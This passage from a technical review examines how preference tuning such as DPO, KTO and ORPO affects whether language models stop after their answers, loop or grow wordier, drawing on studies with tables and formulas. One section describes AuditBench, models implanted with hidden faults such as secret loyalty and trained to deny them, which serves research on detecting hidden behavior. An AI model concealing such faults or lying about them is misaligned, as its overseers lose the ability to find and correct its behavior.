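where $\alpha$ is the coefficient. Meta's stated reasons were to preserve the format of responses and to keep the chosen answers from losing probability. The term also covers the tokens of $a$, which cancel in the DPO loss when the answers share them.

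If the likelihood term includes the end token, it can make up for much of what masking removes. The next table gives the push on the end token's score in the "The sun." example at the start of training, this time with the weights included. It assumes $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a chosen answer of 40 tokens, which is a more realistic length.

| Stop probability | DPO, end tokens included | DPO, end tokens masked | Likelihood term |
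|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

For a model that usually stops, nearly all of the push toward stopping comes from the preference pair, even with masking, but for a model that almost never produces its end token, the likelihood term pushes about 100 times harder than the masked DPO loss. The likelihood term also applies to every pair, including those where the model's own answer ended properly, whereas the DPO figures apply only to overruns. Summing the token losses instead of averaging them makes the likelihood term 40 times stronger in this example.

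The likelihood term helps only if the chosen answer still has its end token. If preprocessing has removed that token, or the mask also applies to the likelihood term, the only signal left is the weaker one from lowering the probability of the stray text.

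## Where has tuning against reference or clean answers reduced the extra text?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve counting a chat model's responses with off-task text after the answer, following SFT and again following DPO with reference answers as the chosen responses. The available evidence comes from related problems. It is strongest for repetition, which several teams have sharply reduced by training the model to prefer an answer that stops properly over one of its own failures.

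SPIN has the right design for testing this, since it pairs reference answers with the model's own, but Chen and colleagues didn't count extra text. They say only that answers from later rounds are typically "more concise than iteration 0", the first round, and closer to the reference answers. That comparison leaves out the SFT model. The SFT model's answer to a question about the economy of Horsham, an English town, has 63 words. The answer grew to about 105 words after one round of SPIN and fell to 75 after three, while the reference answer has 47. None of these answers goes off task, so SPIN had no stray text to remove here.

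Ordinary DPO increased the overrun in Erfanian and colleagues' infilling study, although the model could learn little about where to stop from those preference pairs. *TD-DPO* reports that a model gave the end token a lower probability at the end of the reference answer after DPO than after SFT.

### Pairing clean answers with loops

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) used DPO to repair two chat models at SaluteDevices, with 7 and 29 billion parameters. They searched an archive of the models' responses for two faults. A "cycle" is repeating text that continues until it fills the model's context, the most text it can handle at once. A "repetition" is a passage of more than 20 characters that appears at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters that appears at least twice in a row. They then had their models answer the same requests without either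 fault, which gave about 40,000 pairs with the clean response as the chosen one.

They kept only the pairs in which the SFT model could plausibly have written both responses. Each response's perplexity had to be below the 95th percentile for the model's own responses to that type of task. About 7,000 pairs passed for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger one. Loops are easy to predict and have low perplexity, so the filter probably removed mostly pairs whose clean response the model was unlikely to write. This was a sensible precaution, because DPO learns little from chosen answers that the model would almost never write.

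| Model | Cycles, before DPO | Cycles, after | Repetitions, before DPO | Repetitions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29B | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

These rates come from requests that tend to trigger the faults, so they would be lower in ordinary use. The drop is large for both models and largest for cycles, the fault closest to a response that runs to the length cap. But Kutalev and Markoff don't say whether the cycles began after a finished answer. They also didn't try SFT on the clean responses alone, so we can't tell whether the drop depended on using the cycles as rejected answers.

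Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, describe a more recent repair with serious side effects. They had converted Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to read and write single bytes instead of ordinary tokens. The converted model repeated sequences of eight units of text in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions.

After some SFT on writing style, they turned off a safeguard against loops so that the failures would appear, then sampled four responses per prompt. A clean response had to stop by itself and contain almost no repetition. A bad one reached the 8,192-byte cap, had a repetition rate of at least 10%, or repeated whole sentences.

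In 99% of the resulting pairs the rejected response was the longer one, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634 for the chosen one. Long rejected responses can use up standard DPO's training signal, so Zhang and colleagues divided each answer's gain by its length $|y|$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \gamma\big) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

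They set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, where $\gamma$ widens the gap the loss requires between the two rewards. The last term is the likelihood term described earlier, with $\alpha = 0.2$. If training lowers the probability of each rejected byte by 1%, the margin now grows by only 0.02, compared with 4.9 in standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. If the two responses open with the same text, their effects on it no longer cancel. Each token counts for more in the shorter, chosen response, so training makes the shared opening more likely. The drawback is that training has a weaker effect at the one position where the model should have stopped.

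DPO on 4,460 of these pairs lowered the share of bad responses from 11.9% to 7.7%. But the model's score on 300 grade-school math problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and its mean output tripled from 1,198 to 3,681 bytes. Zhang and colleagues don't say what filled the extra length.

Adding rejection-sampled fine-tuning before DPO gave better results. This step is SFT on only the good responses sampled from the model itself, in this case the shortest correct ones. With this step and 7,004 preference pairs, the mathematics score recovered to 92.7%.

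A third round reduced bad responses to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. Of 252 answers with a reasoning section, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The median was 28 characters, down from 136 and 210 in the first two rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to always using the shortest good response as the chosen one, which favored responses with no reasoning. They changed the rule to require that the chosen response have at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, in the same language, and that the total lengths be as close as possible. The loop should then be the only systematic difference within a pair.

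Another run used only 218 pairs and made repetition worse. During training, the model favored the chosen response in 37.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues advise against training on so few pairs, although one failed run can't show how many are enough. They have since deleted the weights of all these models, so nobody can examine the outputs again.

### Loops in machine translation

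*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) includes the comparison with SFT that Kutalev and Markoff left out. It used a 7-billion-parameter translation model that had already been through SFT and preference tuning. In rare cases, the model's output had little to do with the source sentence. Depending on the target language, 58% to 86% of these failures were repetitive loops.

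Tang and colleagues had the model translate millions of English news sentences into five languages and used an automatic score to find the failures. For each failure, they sampled 40 new translations from the same model and took the best as the chosen answer. This gave 671 to 8,349 pairs per language without human reference translations. The loss combined a preference term with an SFT term, as ORPO's does.

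On nearly half a million new sentences per language, the failure rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the preference data, it fell from 0.273% to 0.030%. The automatic score used to build the preference pairs was also used to measure the result, but a separate detector based on repeated phrases confirmed the improvement. Translation quality dropped by one point on a 100-point scale, and mixing in ordinary preference pairs recovered most of the loss.

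Tang and colleagues trained on the same data with each part of the loss alone to find out which part mattered. The table gives the number of failed translations on a second set of about the same size.

| Target language | Before | SFT loss only | Preference loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 216 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 124 | 5 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 441 | 72 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 127 | 83,836 | 2 |
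| Chinese | 2,178 | 931 | 174 | 73 |

In four of the five languages, the preference loss alone did far better than the SFT loss alone, which left Czech, German and Icelandic worse than before. In Russian, however, the model trained with the preference loss alone broke down on about 18% of sentences. Those breakdowns account for almost all of its failures and explain its poor average, which Tang and colleagues emphasize: a failure rate of 3.556%, against 0.078% for the SFT loss alone. Training against the rejected loops seems to have produced most of the improvement, while the SFT loss guarded against a collapse like the Russian one. ORPO's advantage over DPO in the infilling study fits this pattern.

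The study shows that preference tuning can suppress looping translations. Because these loops often replace a correct translation instead of following one, this is slightly different from showing that tuning makes a model stop after a complete answer.

### Speech recognition and the last spoken word

In speech recognition, the correct ending is clear because the transcript should end when the speaker stops. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, adapted a system built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to telephone calls about banking. Privacy makes real recordings hard to obtain, so they trained the system on 54 hours of computer-generated speech and tested it on real calls. They compared SFT on the reference transcripts with a form of reinforcement learning.

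This is not preference tuning, as there are no chosen and rejected answers. The model writes four transcripts of each recording, and a program scores each one against the reference transcript. Training makes the transcripts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score is one minus the word error rate:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{omitted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

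Suppose the speaker says "the sun" and the model adds "which planet is largest". Four inserted words against a two-word reference give an error rate of 2 and a reward of -1. A perfect transcript gets a reward of 1. If three of the four transcripts are perfect and the other has this extra text, the average reward is 0.5. The transcript with extra text gets a negative weight three times as large as the positive weight on each perfect transcript. If all four transcripts are identical, the model learns nothing from that recording.

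| Training on synthetic speech | Word error rate | Inserted words | Omitted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.44% | 42.18% | 5.68% |
| SFT | 36.71% | 24.79% | 2.55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.09% | 8.39% | 5.15% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 20.21% | 8.60% | 3.66% |

Inserted words can occur anywhere in a transcript, but after SFT, the transcripts of some short utterances had tens or even hundreds of extra words after the end of the speech. Reinforcement learning removed most of these long additions. Kumar and colleagues also tracked the average probability each model assigned to its tokens around the end of the reference transcript. For the SFT model, this probability stayed high past that point, and the model kept generating text. After reinforcement learning, the probability dropped sharply there. They interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned when not to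 continue, though the probability of the generated tokens is not the same as the probability of stopping.

The model trained by reinforcement learning alone left out twice as many words as the SFT model. The reward may explain this, because omissions can lower it by at most 1 point (the model can't leave out more words than the speaker said), while the penalty for extra words has no limit. Running SFT before reinforcement learning reduced the omissions and kept nearly all of the reduction in inserted words. Kumar and colleagues also tried an explicit penalty for wrong length, with a mix of real and synthetic speech, but it raised insertions slightly, from 3.82% to 4.52%.

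Most of the extra text came from the mismatch between synthetic and real speech. When Kumar and colleagues trained on real calls, the insertion rate was only 2.99% after SFT and 1.98% after further reinforcement learning. A chat model already trained on good examples of its own task would probably gain about as little from reinforcement learning.

### Length tests in mathematics and general questions

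Two studies from 2025 measured average answer length before and after preference tuning, though this measure is weaker evidence for the reasons given earlier. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics and measured the length of its answers to 50 test problems.

| Training | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|
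| None | 289 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 426 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs, no SFT | 568 |
| Average in the training data | 457 |

DPO after SFT made answers longer, which brought their average length closer to that of the training data. The more useful comparison is with DPO alone, whose answers averaged 111 characters longer than the training data. On a problem about the price of a pair of boots, that model wrote the same line about the total cost five times and never reached an answer. The model trained with both methods gave the right price, $104, and stopped. A little SFT before DPO therefore seems to have prevented some rambling that DPO alone did not.

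The preference pairs came from an SFT model's responses, which GPT-4o graded for correctness and format. A response earned full marks only if its last line contained nothing but the final number, so the best answers ended cleanly. But the SFT model had already learned the format, so its rejected answers may rarely have shown the rambling that appeared when the untrained model went straight to DPO.

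*Controlled Diversity* (Schenke and Baumann, 2025) came closer to the design of the direct test. Schenke and Baumann asked Llama 3.1 8B for answers of a stated length, measured in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimeters of print. Each target was the length of an existing ChatGPT answer to the same question, and that answer served as the reference answer in SFT and the chosen answer in preference tuning. The rejected answers appear to have come from the SFT model.

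Before training, the answers missed the target length by 108% on average. Three passes of SFT over 128,000 examples reduced that to 6.05%. DPO on 32,000 pairs then lowered it to 4.64%, and ORPO lowered it to 3.12%. Ten passes of SFT alone reached only 5.35%. The DPO model was significantly worse than the SFT model on targets in characters and seconds, while ORPO improved on all four kinds of target. None of these gains carried over to targets in words, which the training hadn't included.

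The average also counts answers that are too short, so it doesn't measure extra text directly, but it does limit how many answers could have run far too long. An answer five times the target length misses by 400%, so at most about 1.5% of the SFT model's answers could have been that long, and at most 0.8% of the ORPO model's. SFT had already removed most of whatever overrun there was. Schenke and Baumann did not separate the remaining long misses from the short ones.

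Preference tuning can also shorten answers simply because the chosen answers are short. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO cut the average answer to multiple-choice questions about stories from 28 words to 15. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, cut it to two words, which was just the answer itself. A variant of DPO meant to offset the difference in style answered some questions correctly that the other models got wrong, because it first recalled the relevant part of the story. But 3% to 14% of its responses ran past 1,000 words. In those responses, the model typically gave the answer 6% of the way through, then kept repeating an explanatory sentence.

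## When does preference tuning leave the extra text in place or create it?

Preference tuning can make a model keep writing after its answer, even if it stopped reliably after SFT. If the chosen answers contain invented user messages, the model learns to write them. Training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers can also lower the end token's probability, even when every answer in the data ends properly, and more training can make this worse. Either problem can still occur when the chosen answers are reference answers.

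### Invented user messages in the chosen answers

*AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models with deliberately implanted faults, such as constant flattery or secret loyalty to one country. Researchers use them to test methods for finding hidden behavior. The team implanted the faults in Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), then trained the models not to admit to them. Half the models got this training through SFT and half through KTO, which uses single answers labelled good or bad.

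To make the KTO data, the team used another model to try to provoke confessions over several turns. They labelled responses that confessed as bad and versions with the confession edited out as good. They also added 1,000 conversations in which a model displayed the implanted fault, all labelled good.

The team later scanned 11,060 transcripts of conversations with the finished models and found an invented user message in 2,240 of them, about a fifth. Of these, 2,235 came from KTO models. In the published example, the model ends its reply with a question and then writes the user's next request.

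The cause was an error in the data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's response, always as the good answer. The preceding text presumably ended with an assistant's message, so training rewarded the model for following its own message with the user's reply. The team doesn't say which step introduced the error. It may have come from the added conversations, since they appeared only among the good answers.

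The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. To check the repair, they took the worst-affected model, whose implanted fault was to grow peppier as a conversation went on, and sampled 200 responses to each of 20 prompts. This test produced the fall from 66.3% to 0.6% mentioned earlier, and inspection showed that the remaining 0.6% were false alarms. The original Llama model and a version given the same fault through SFT instead of KTO never invented a user message in this test.

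Half of the 20 prompts came from conversations that had already triggered the problem, so 66.3% overstates how often it would occur in ordinary use. Still, the comparison shows that preference tuning can create off-task continuation in a model that had none, and that correcting the examples can remove it. It doesn't show that KTO is riskier than SFT, because the team found the error only in the KTO data.

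Reference answers can have the same defect if a script cuts them out of longer conversations at the wrong message. Developers can catch this by checking who wrote each chosen answer and whether it contains a second speaker's marker.

The team also checked three of the repaired models for other side effects. On four tests of instruction following, the models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance. They still sometimes drifted off topic or made claims they had no basis for, such as how many parameters they have. The team considers this behavior a normal side effect of narrow fine-tuning, whereas the invented user messages came from a specific mistake.

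### Proper endings that still weaken the end token

Meta's reason for masking end tokens in Llama 3 was that DPO raises their probability after chosen answers and lowers it after rejected ones. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) made an early measurement of DPO's effect on the end token in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model with DPO on about 64,000 pairs of AI-written responses scored by GPT-4, then compared each token's probability with its value under the SFT model. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end token's probability fell the most. With a smaller $\beta$, which ties the model less closely to the reference model, the drop was larger and the responses were generally longer.

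Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the loss with no reference model. It replaces the gain $g(y)$ with the plain log probability of the answer:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

With each method at its best setting, average responses were 1.8 times as long as the SFT model's after DPO and 3.6 times as long after DPO without a reference model. Without the reference model, the end token's probabilities were more extreme overall but differed less between the ends of chosen and rejected answers. According to the paper, this suggests that the reference model stabilizes DPO.

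The extra text in their samples stays on task, however. When asked for a Somali flatbread recipe, the model trained without a reference model added a long list of toppings, serving suggestions and a cheerful farewell, and then stopped. A lower stop probability can therefore make a model wordier without making it invent questions or loop. The DPO model scored 16.25 on a test of instruction following, against 7.57 for the SFT model, so the longer answers didn't prevent a large improvement.

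DPO can still lower the probability of the end token when the two answers are nearly identical. *TAB-PO* (2026), a study of preference tuning for structured data, gives two reasons. The end token comes after the first difference between the answers, and from there on even matching tokens' contributions to the DPO loss need not cancel. DPO also sets no minimum for the probability of any single token in the chosen answer.

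### Looping replies in autism therapy

*TD-DPO* provides the most detailed evidence that DPO can make a model worse at stopping after its answer. The researchers built a Chinese-language model to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children. After SFT on real clinical dialogues, the remaining problem was sycophancy, meaning that the model went along with children's mistakes. For example, it should not reply "That's right" when a child says an apple is blue.

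To build each preference pair, GPT-4.1 made minimal edits to a response from a therapist model fine-tuned on the same dialogues. If the response was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 corrected it to produce the chosen answer. If it was good, GPT-4.1 made it worse to produce the rejected answer. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The chosen answers are therefore not the reference answers from SFT, though about half of each pair's material comes from a model trained on those reference answers.

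The table gives the test results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The second column is the share of replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy, and the repetition rate measures repeated four-token sequences. SimPO uses no reference model and averages log probabilities over an answer's length.

| Training | Not sycophantic | Mean tokens | 30 tokens or more | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
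| SFT | 58.2% | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.98% |
| SFT, then DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.13% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.36% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 70.3% | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.50% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.55% | 0.33% |

DPO greatly reduced sycophancy but nearly doubled the average reply length. Some growth was likely because the chosen answers in the training pairs were somewhat longer than the rejected ones, at about 16 characters against 13. But the number of replies with at least 30 tokens rose from 4 to 19 out of 182. If the other replies had kept their usual length, those 19 would have had to average about 90 tokens to produce the new mean. The mean length also nearly doubled on ordinary therapy dialogues, from 10.3 to 19.3 tokens.

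The researchers traced the long replies to the end token. In the stop-probability test described earlier, the median stop probability was lower after DPO than after SFT at every step. There were also more prompts after DPO on which the stop probability never rose above 0.3 or 0.5. This is direct evidence that DPO can weaken a tendency to stop that SFT taught.

Their remedy changes the weights of the tokens in the rejected answer. A program finds the stretches of text that the two answers share. In the rejected answer, the log probability of each edited token counts double and that of each shared token counts half. The chosen answer keeps its normal weights. With this change, the stop probability returned almost to its level after SFT, and the long replies nearly disappeared.

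The researchers attribute the improvement to smaller changes in shared text generally, but the weights may also help in a more specific way. Both answers finish with the end token, so the matching should treat it as shared, which halves the downward push on it after the rejected answer. If the network treats the ends of the two answers alike, this leaves a net push of $0.5(1-p)$ toward stopping, where $p$ is the stop probability at the end of either answer.

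The researchers also tested the same weights on the chosen answers alone and on both answers, which makes it possible to check this explanation:

| Where the new weights apply | Weight on shared tokens, chosen | Weight on shared tokens, rejected | Mean tokens | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers only | 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.33% |
| Both answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Neither (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 1 | 17.8 | 4.13% |
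| Chosen answers only | 0.5 | 1 | 17.2 | 5.28% |

Repetition is lowest where the weights favor stopping and highest where they work against it. When the weights are equal, repetition is lower if both are small. The pattern isn't perfect, because DPO produced more repetition than the chosen-only version on the ordinary dialogues. The weights also affect every other shared token, and the study didn't vary the end token's weight alone.

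The longer replies come more from how ordinary DPO weighs the pairs than from the pairs themselves. Training on the same pairs with SimPO or ORPO didn't lengthen the replies, although it reduced sycophancy less than DPO did. Giving no weight to the tokens shared by both answers brought the mean reply length down to 9.3 tokens, close to the SFT model's. When the researchers dropped the instruction to change as little as possible, DPO's replies still averaged 19.2 tokens, so the similarity of the two answers doesn't seem to be the main cause.

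### When the model's own answer was already right

The preference pairs that matter most for this question use a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Two studies by the same researchers used such pairs and got opposite results.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model about Japanese news articles published after its original training. They trained it on paraphrases of 128 articles, then ran SFT on 6,400 questions with reference answers. Finally, they had the model answer the same questions and ran DPO with the reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's answers as the rejected ones.

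One question was which three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze had topped a chart in Thailand. The SFT model named all three correctly, then added an invented claim that one had been number one for six weeks and a remark that his songs were very popular there. After DPO, the model named only the songs.

In the first round of training, accuracy on a sample of 100 training questions rose from 38% after SFT to 67% after DPO. Without the SFT step, DPO brought accuracy to only 26%. These scores don't measure how often DPO removed extra text, since a model can also improve by getting more facts right. The Fujii Kaze answer is a single example, and its extra sentences were still about the singer. Most of the rejected answers in this study were wrong, so lowering their probability was generally useful.

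In *Style-Debiased DPO*, the same two researchers studied the case where most of the model's own answers are right. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on texts about 265 articles, mostly stories, and then built 52,582 pairs in the same way, without an SFT step in between. An AI judge found about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. In those pairs, the two answers differ mainly in length and wording.

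For example, one multiple-choice question asks how a character named Charlie feels about the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The reference answer gives its reasoning and ends with "Answer: C." The model's answer also reasons its way to "Answer: C." but then repeats the text of the option, beginning with "He finds its grandeur hollow". DPO lowers the probability of everything in the model's answer, which discourages the correct reasoning along with the unnecessary repetition.

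After ordinary DPO, the model's shorter answers often gave only the option letter, although the prompt asked for reasoning first. Accuracy fell slightly, from 56.2% to 54.6%. So tuning on reference answers can remove both the text after the answer and useful text before it.

The same design also produced runaway responses on a second set of questions, about facts that have changed over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year. The reference answers average only three words. Ordinary DPO lowered the median answer length of a Llama 3.1 model from 4 words to 3 but raised the mean from 6 to 40. The share of answers longer than 1,000 words rose from 0.0% to 1.9%, or roughly 670 of the 35,276 answers.

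This is probably the closest published case of DPO on reference answers making the problem worse. Yamamoto and Kawahara don't describe those long answers, so we can't tell whether each one begins with a finished answer. They write that ordinary DPO never shows the endless repetition they saw with their own method, but an answer of over 1,000 words to a question that needs three words has clearly gone wrong. The same training reduced the mean answer to 3 words in both a Qwen3 and a Gemma 4 model, so the problem isn't inevitable.

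### Reversing the preference

To keep DPO from punishing correct answers, Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the preference whenever the model's own answer is right. With $m$ as the DPO margin and $f$ as the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, the basic form of their loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(m) & \text{if the model's own answer is wrong} \\ -\dfrac{f}{1-f}\,\log \sigma(-m) & \text{if it is right} \end{cases}$$

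On the story questions, $f$ is about one third, so each reversed pair has a weight of one half. There are twice as many reversed pairs as other pairs, so the two groups have equal total weight. If both groups show the same difference in style, their effects on style cancel at the start of training, and only the effect of the difference in facts remains.

The method raised accuracy on the story questions from 56.2% to 59.2%. On the questions about changing facts, accuracy reached 98.2%, compared with 88.5% before preference tuning and 73.8% after ordinary DPO. But the mean answer to the story questions grew to 200 words.

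But reversing the preference also affects stopping, because every reference answer to a multiple-choice question ends with the chosen letter and the end token, and training on a reversed pair lowers the probability of that ending. In early runs, the model lost the ability to stop, and most responses repeated a sentence until they reached the length cap. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to the number of reversed pairs, which make up two thirds of the data. However, their weights should offset that number at the start of training, so the balance must have failed later, unless the early runs used different weights.

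Leaving the end token out of the loss for both answers fixed most of this. Even so, 2.8% of responses to the story questions ran past 1,000 words when accuracy was highest, and this rose to 14.0% by the end of training. In one of these long responses, the model chose option B and then repeated 23 times a sentence about what was and wasn't in the article.

The Chrysler Building pair suggests why the fix is incomplete. The reference answer stops after "Answer: C.", while the model's own answer continues with "He". A reversed pair raises the probability of "He" at that position whether or not the loss includes the end token, which makes stopping less likely. Pairs with wrong answers have the opposite effect, but the two groups are guaranteed to balance only at the start. Nobody has tested this explanation, though it fits where the long responses go wrong.

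The repetition was even more common on the questions about changing facts, where 18.4% of answers ran past 1,000 words. In a sample of 300 such answers, 95% of the sentences were copies of one or two sentences. One answer stated 113 times that a player had been in the Hungarian national team from 1996 to 1997. Yet the AI judge marked 98.8% of the very long answers correct, because it checked only whether they contained the right fact and no contradiction. The method's score of 98.2% therefore doesn't reflect that nearly one answer in five failed to stop. On the story questions, by contrast, responses that hit the cap were less accurate than normal ones (44.5% against 60.0%).

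A less drastic method, SamPO, avoided the problem on the story questions. It still trains the model to prefer the reference answer, but it counts the same number of tokens from each answer, sampling at random from the longer one, so that a long rejected answer doesn't dominate the loss. No response ran past 1,000 words, and accuracy rose to 57.3%. However, the model had stopped giving reasons, and its answers averaged two words.

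### Training too hard or too long

The amount of training can decide whether DPO makes answers too short or too long. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran ordinary DPO twice on the story questions, using the same pairs each time. In the second run, they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| DPO run | Mean words | Median words | Answers in the required format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
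| Before DPO | 28 | 11 | 95.4% | 56.2% |
| Lower learning rate | 15 | 5 | 97.1% | 54.6% |
| Doubled learning rate | 223 | 35 | 63.9% | 47.0% |

The reference answers to these questions average 61 words and the model's own answers 135, so the data doesn't explain why the model wrote 223 words. The wide gap between the mean and the median suggests that some responses became extremely long. More than a third of the answers no longer followed the required format, so the stronger training seems to have damaged the model generally, including its ability to stop. DPO's collapse on code infilling, where the code also got worse, looks similar.

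With a constant learning rate, the total change to a model grows roughly with the learning rate times the number of steps. A developer can limit the damage by lowering the rate, stopping early or using fewer pairs. A very small $\beta$ is also risky because it lets the model move further from the reference model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 improved a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, but at 0.005 its text degenerated.

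Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. Between the halfway point and the end of training with reversed preferences, accuracy on the story questions fell by only 1.2 points, less than the typical difference between repeated runs. The median response grew from 140 to 150 words, but the mean nearly doubled, from 200 to 382, and the share of responses longer than 1,000 words rose fivefold. A developer who saved the model at regular intervals and counted the responses that hit the length cap would have seen the problem growing well before training ended.

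## Why do preference-tuned models that stop properly still write longer answers?

Preference tuning can remove every invented question and loop from a model's responses and still make the average response longer. Suppose a model's answers average 200 tokens, and one response in 100 also has 2,000 tokens of stray text, so the average response is 220 tokens. Removing the stray text lowers the average to 200, but if the same training makes the answers themselves 20% longer, the average rises to 240. The answers grow partly because of the judgments behind the preference data and partly because of the way DPO adds up log-probabilities over an answer.

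### Judges that prefer longer answers

AI judges often rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this for medical answers by comparing how the same judge ranked different answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote each answer. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better on one set of questions and 1.7 to 3.0 places better on a set of conversations. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer medical answer can be more complete.

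Reward models can pick up the same preference, but not all of them do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to grade-school math problems. An older model, built on DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise (75–85%) than when it was verbose (56–71%). Length may still affect scores more in open-ended chat, where a reward model has less to check than in a math problem.

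### How DPO lengthens answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one of conversations and one of summaries. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well above the averages for both chosen and rejected answers.

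Park and colleagues scored answers using the gain $g(y)$ from the DPO loss and checked how closely the scores tracked length. The scores barely tracked length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of their variation on answers the DPO model wrote itself. The model had learned a preference for length that appeared mainly on text unlike its training data.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the extra length to the DPO loss. The loss sums the gain in log-probability over an answer's tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training raises the probability of every token in both by 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between them grows by about 0.1, although the model has learned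 nothing about which answer is better.

If the chosen answer is the shorter one, lowering every token's probability widens the margin instead. That might explain why training on shorter chosen answers lowered a model's scores in the same study. Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was always longer, and separately on 27,000 in which it was always shorter. The average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before DPO, 51.0 after the first run and 40.6 after the second. On instruction following, the second model's score fell from 37.2 to 6.0.

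In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue instead from the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. This derivative is far larger for a long answer because the answer's probability is so small. But this comparison overstates the imbalance, because DPO's derivative with respect to log probability is the same size for both answers. They are right, though, that lowering the probability of a long rejected answer doesn't guarantee that the model will write the short chosen one.

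### Three corrections and their effect

Park and colleagues add a length penalty to the DPO margin:

$$m = \beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, which cuts the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in its gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.73. Pairs whose chosen answer is shorter therefore influence training more. At equal length, models trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries.

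SamPO, the down-sampling method from Lu and colleagues mentioned earlier, counts the same number of tokens from each answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues instead reduce the weight of every token beyond the length of the shorter answer. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores those extra tokens. The best weights for their three chat models were between 0.3 and 0.6.

They compared all three corrections on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. The table gives mean response length in tokens.

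| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length penalty | Down-sampling | Reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, after SFT | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, after SFT | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 |
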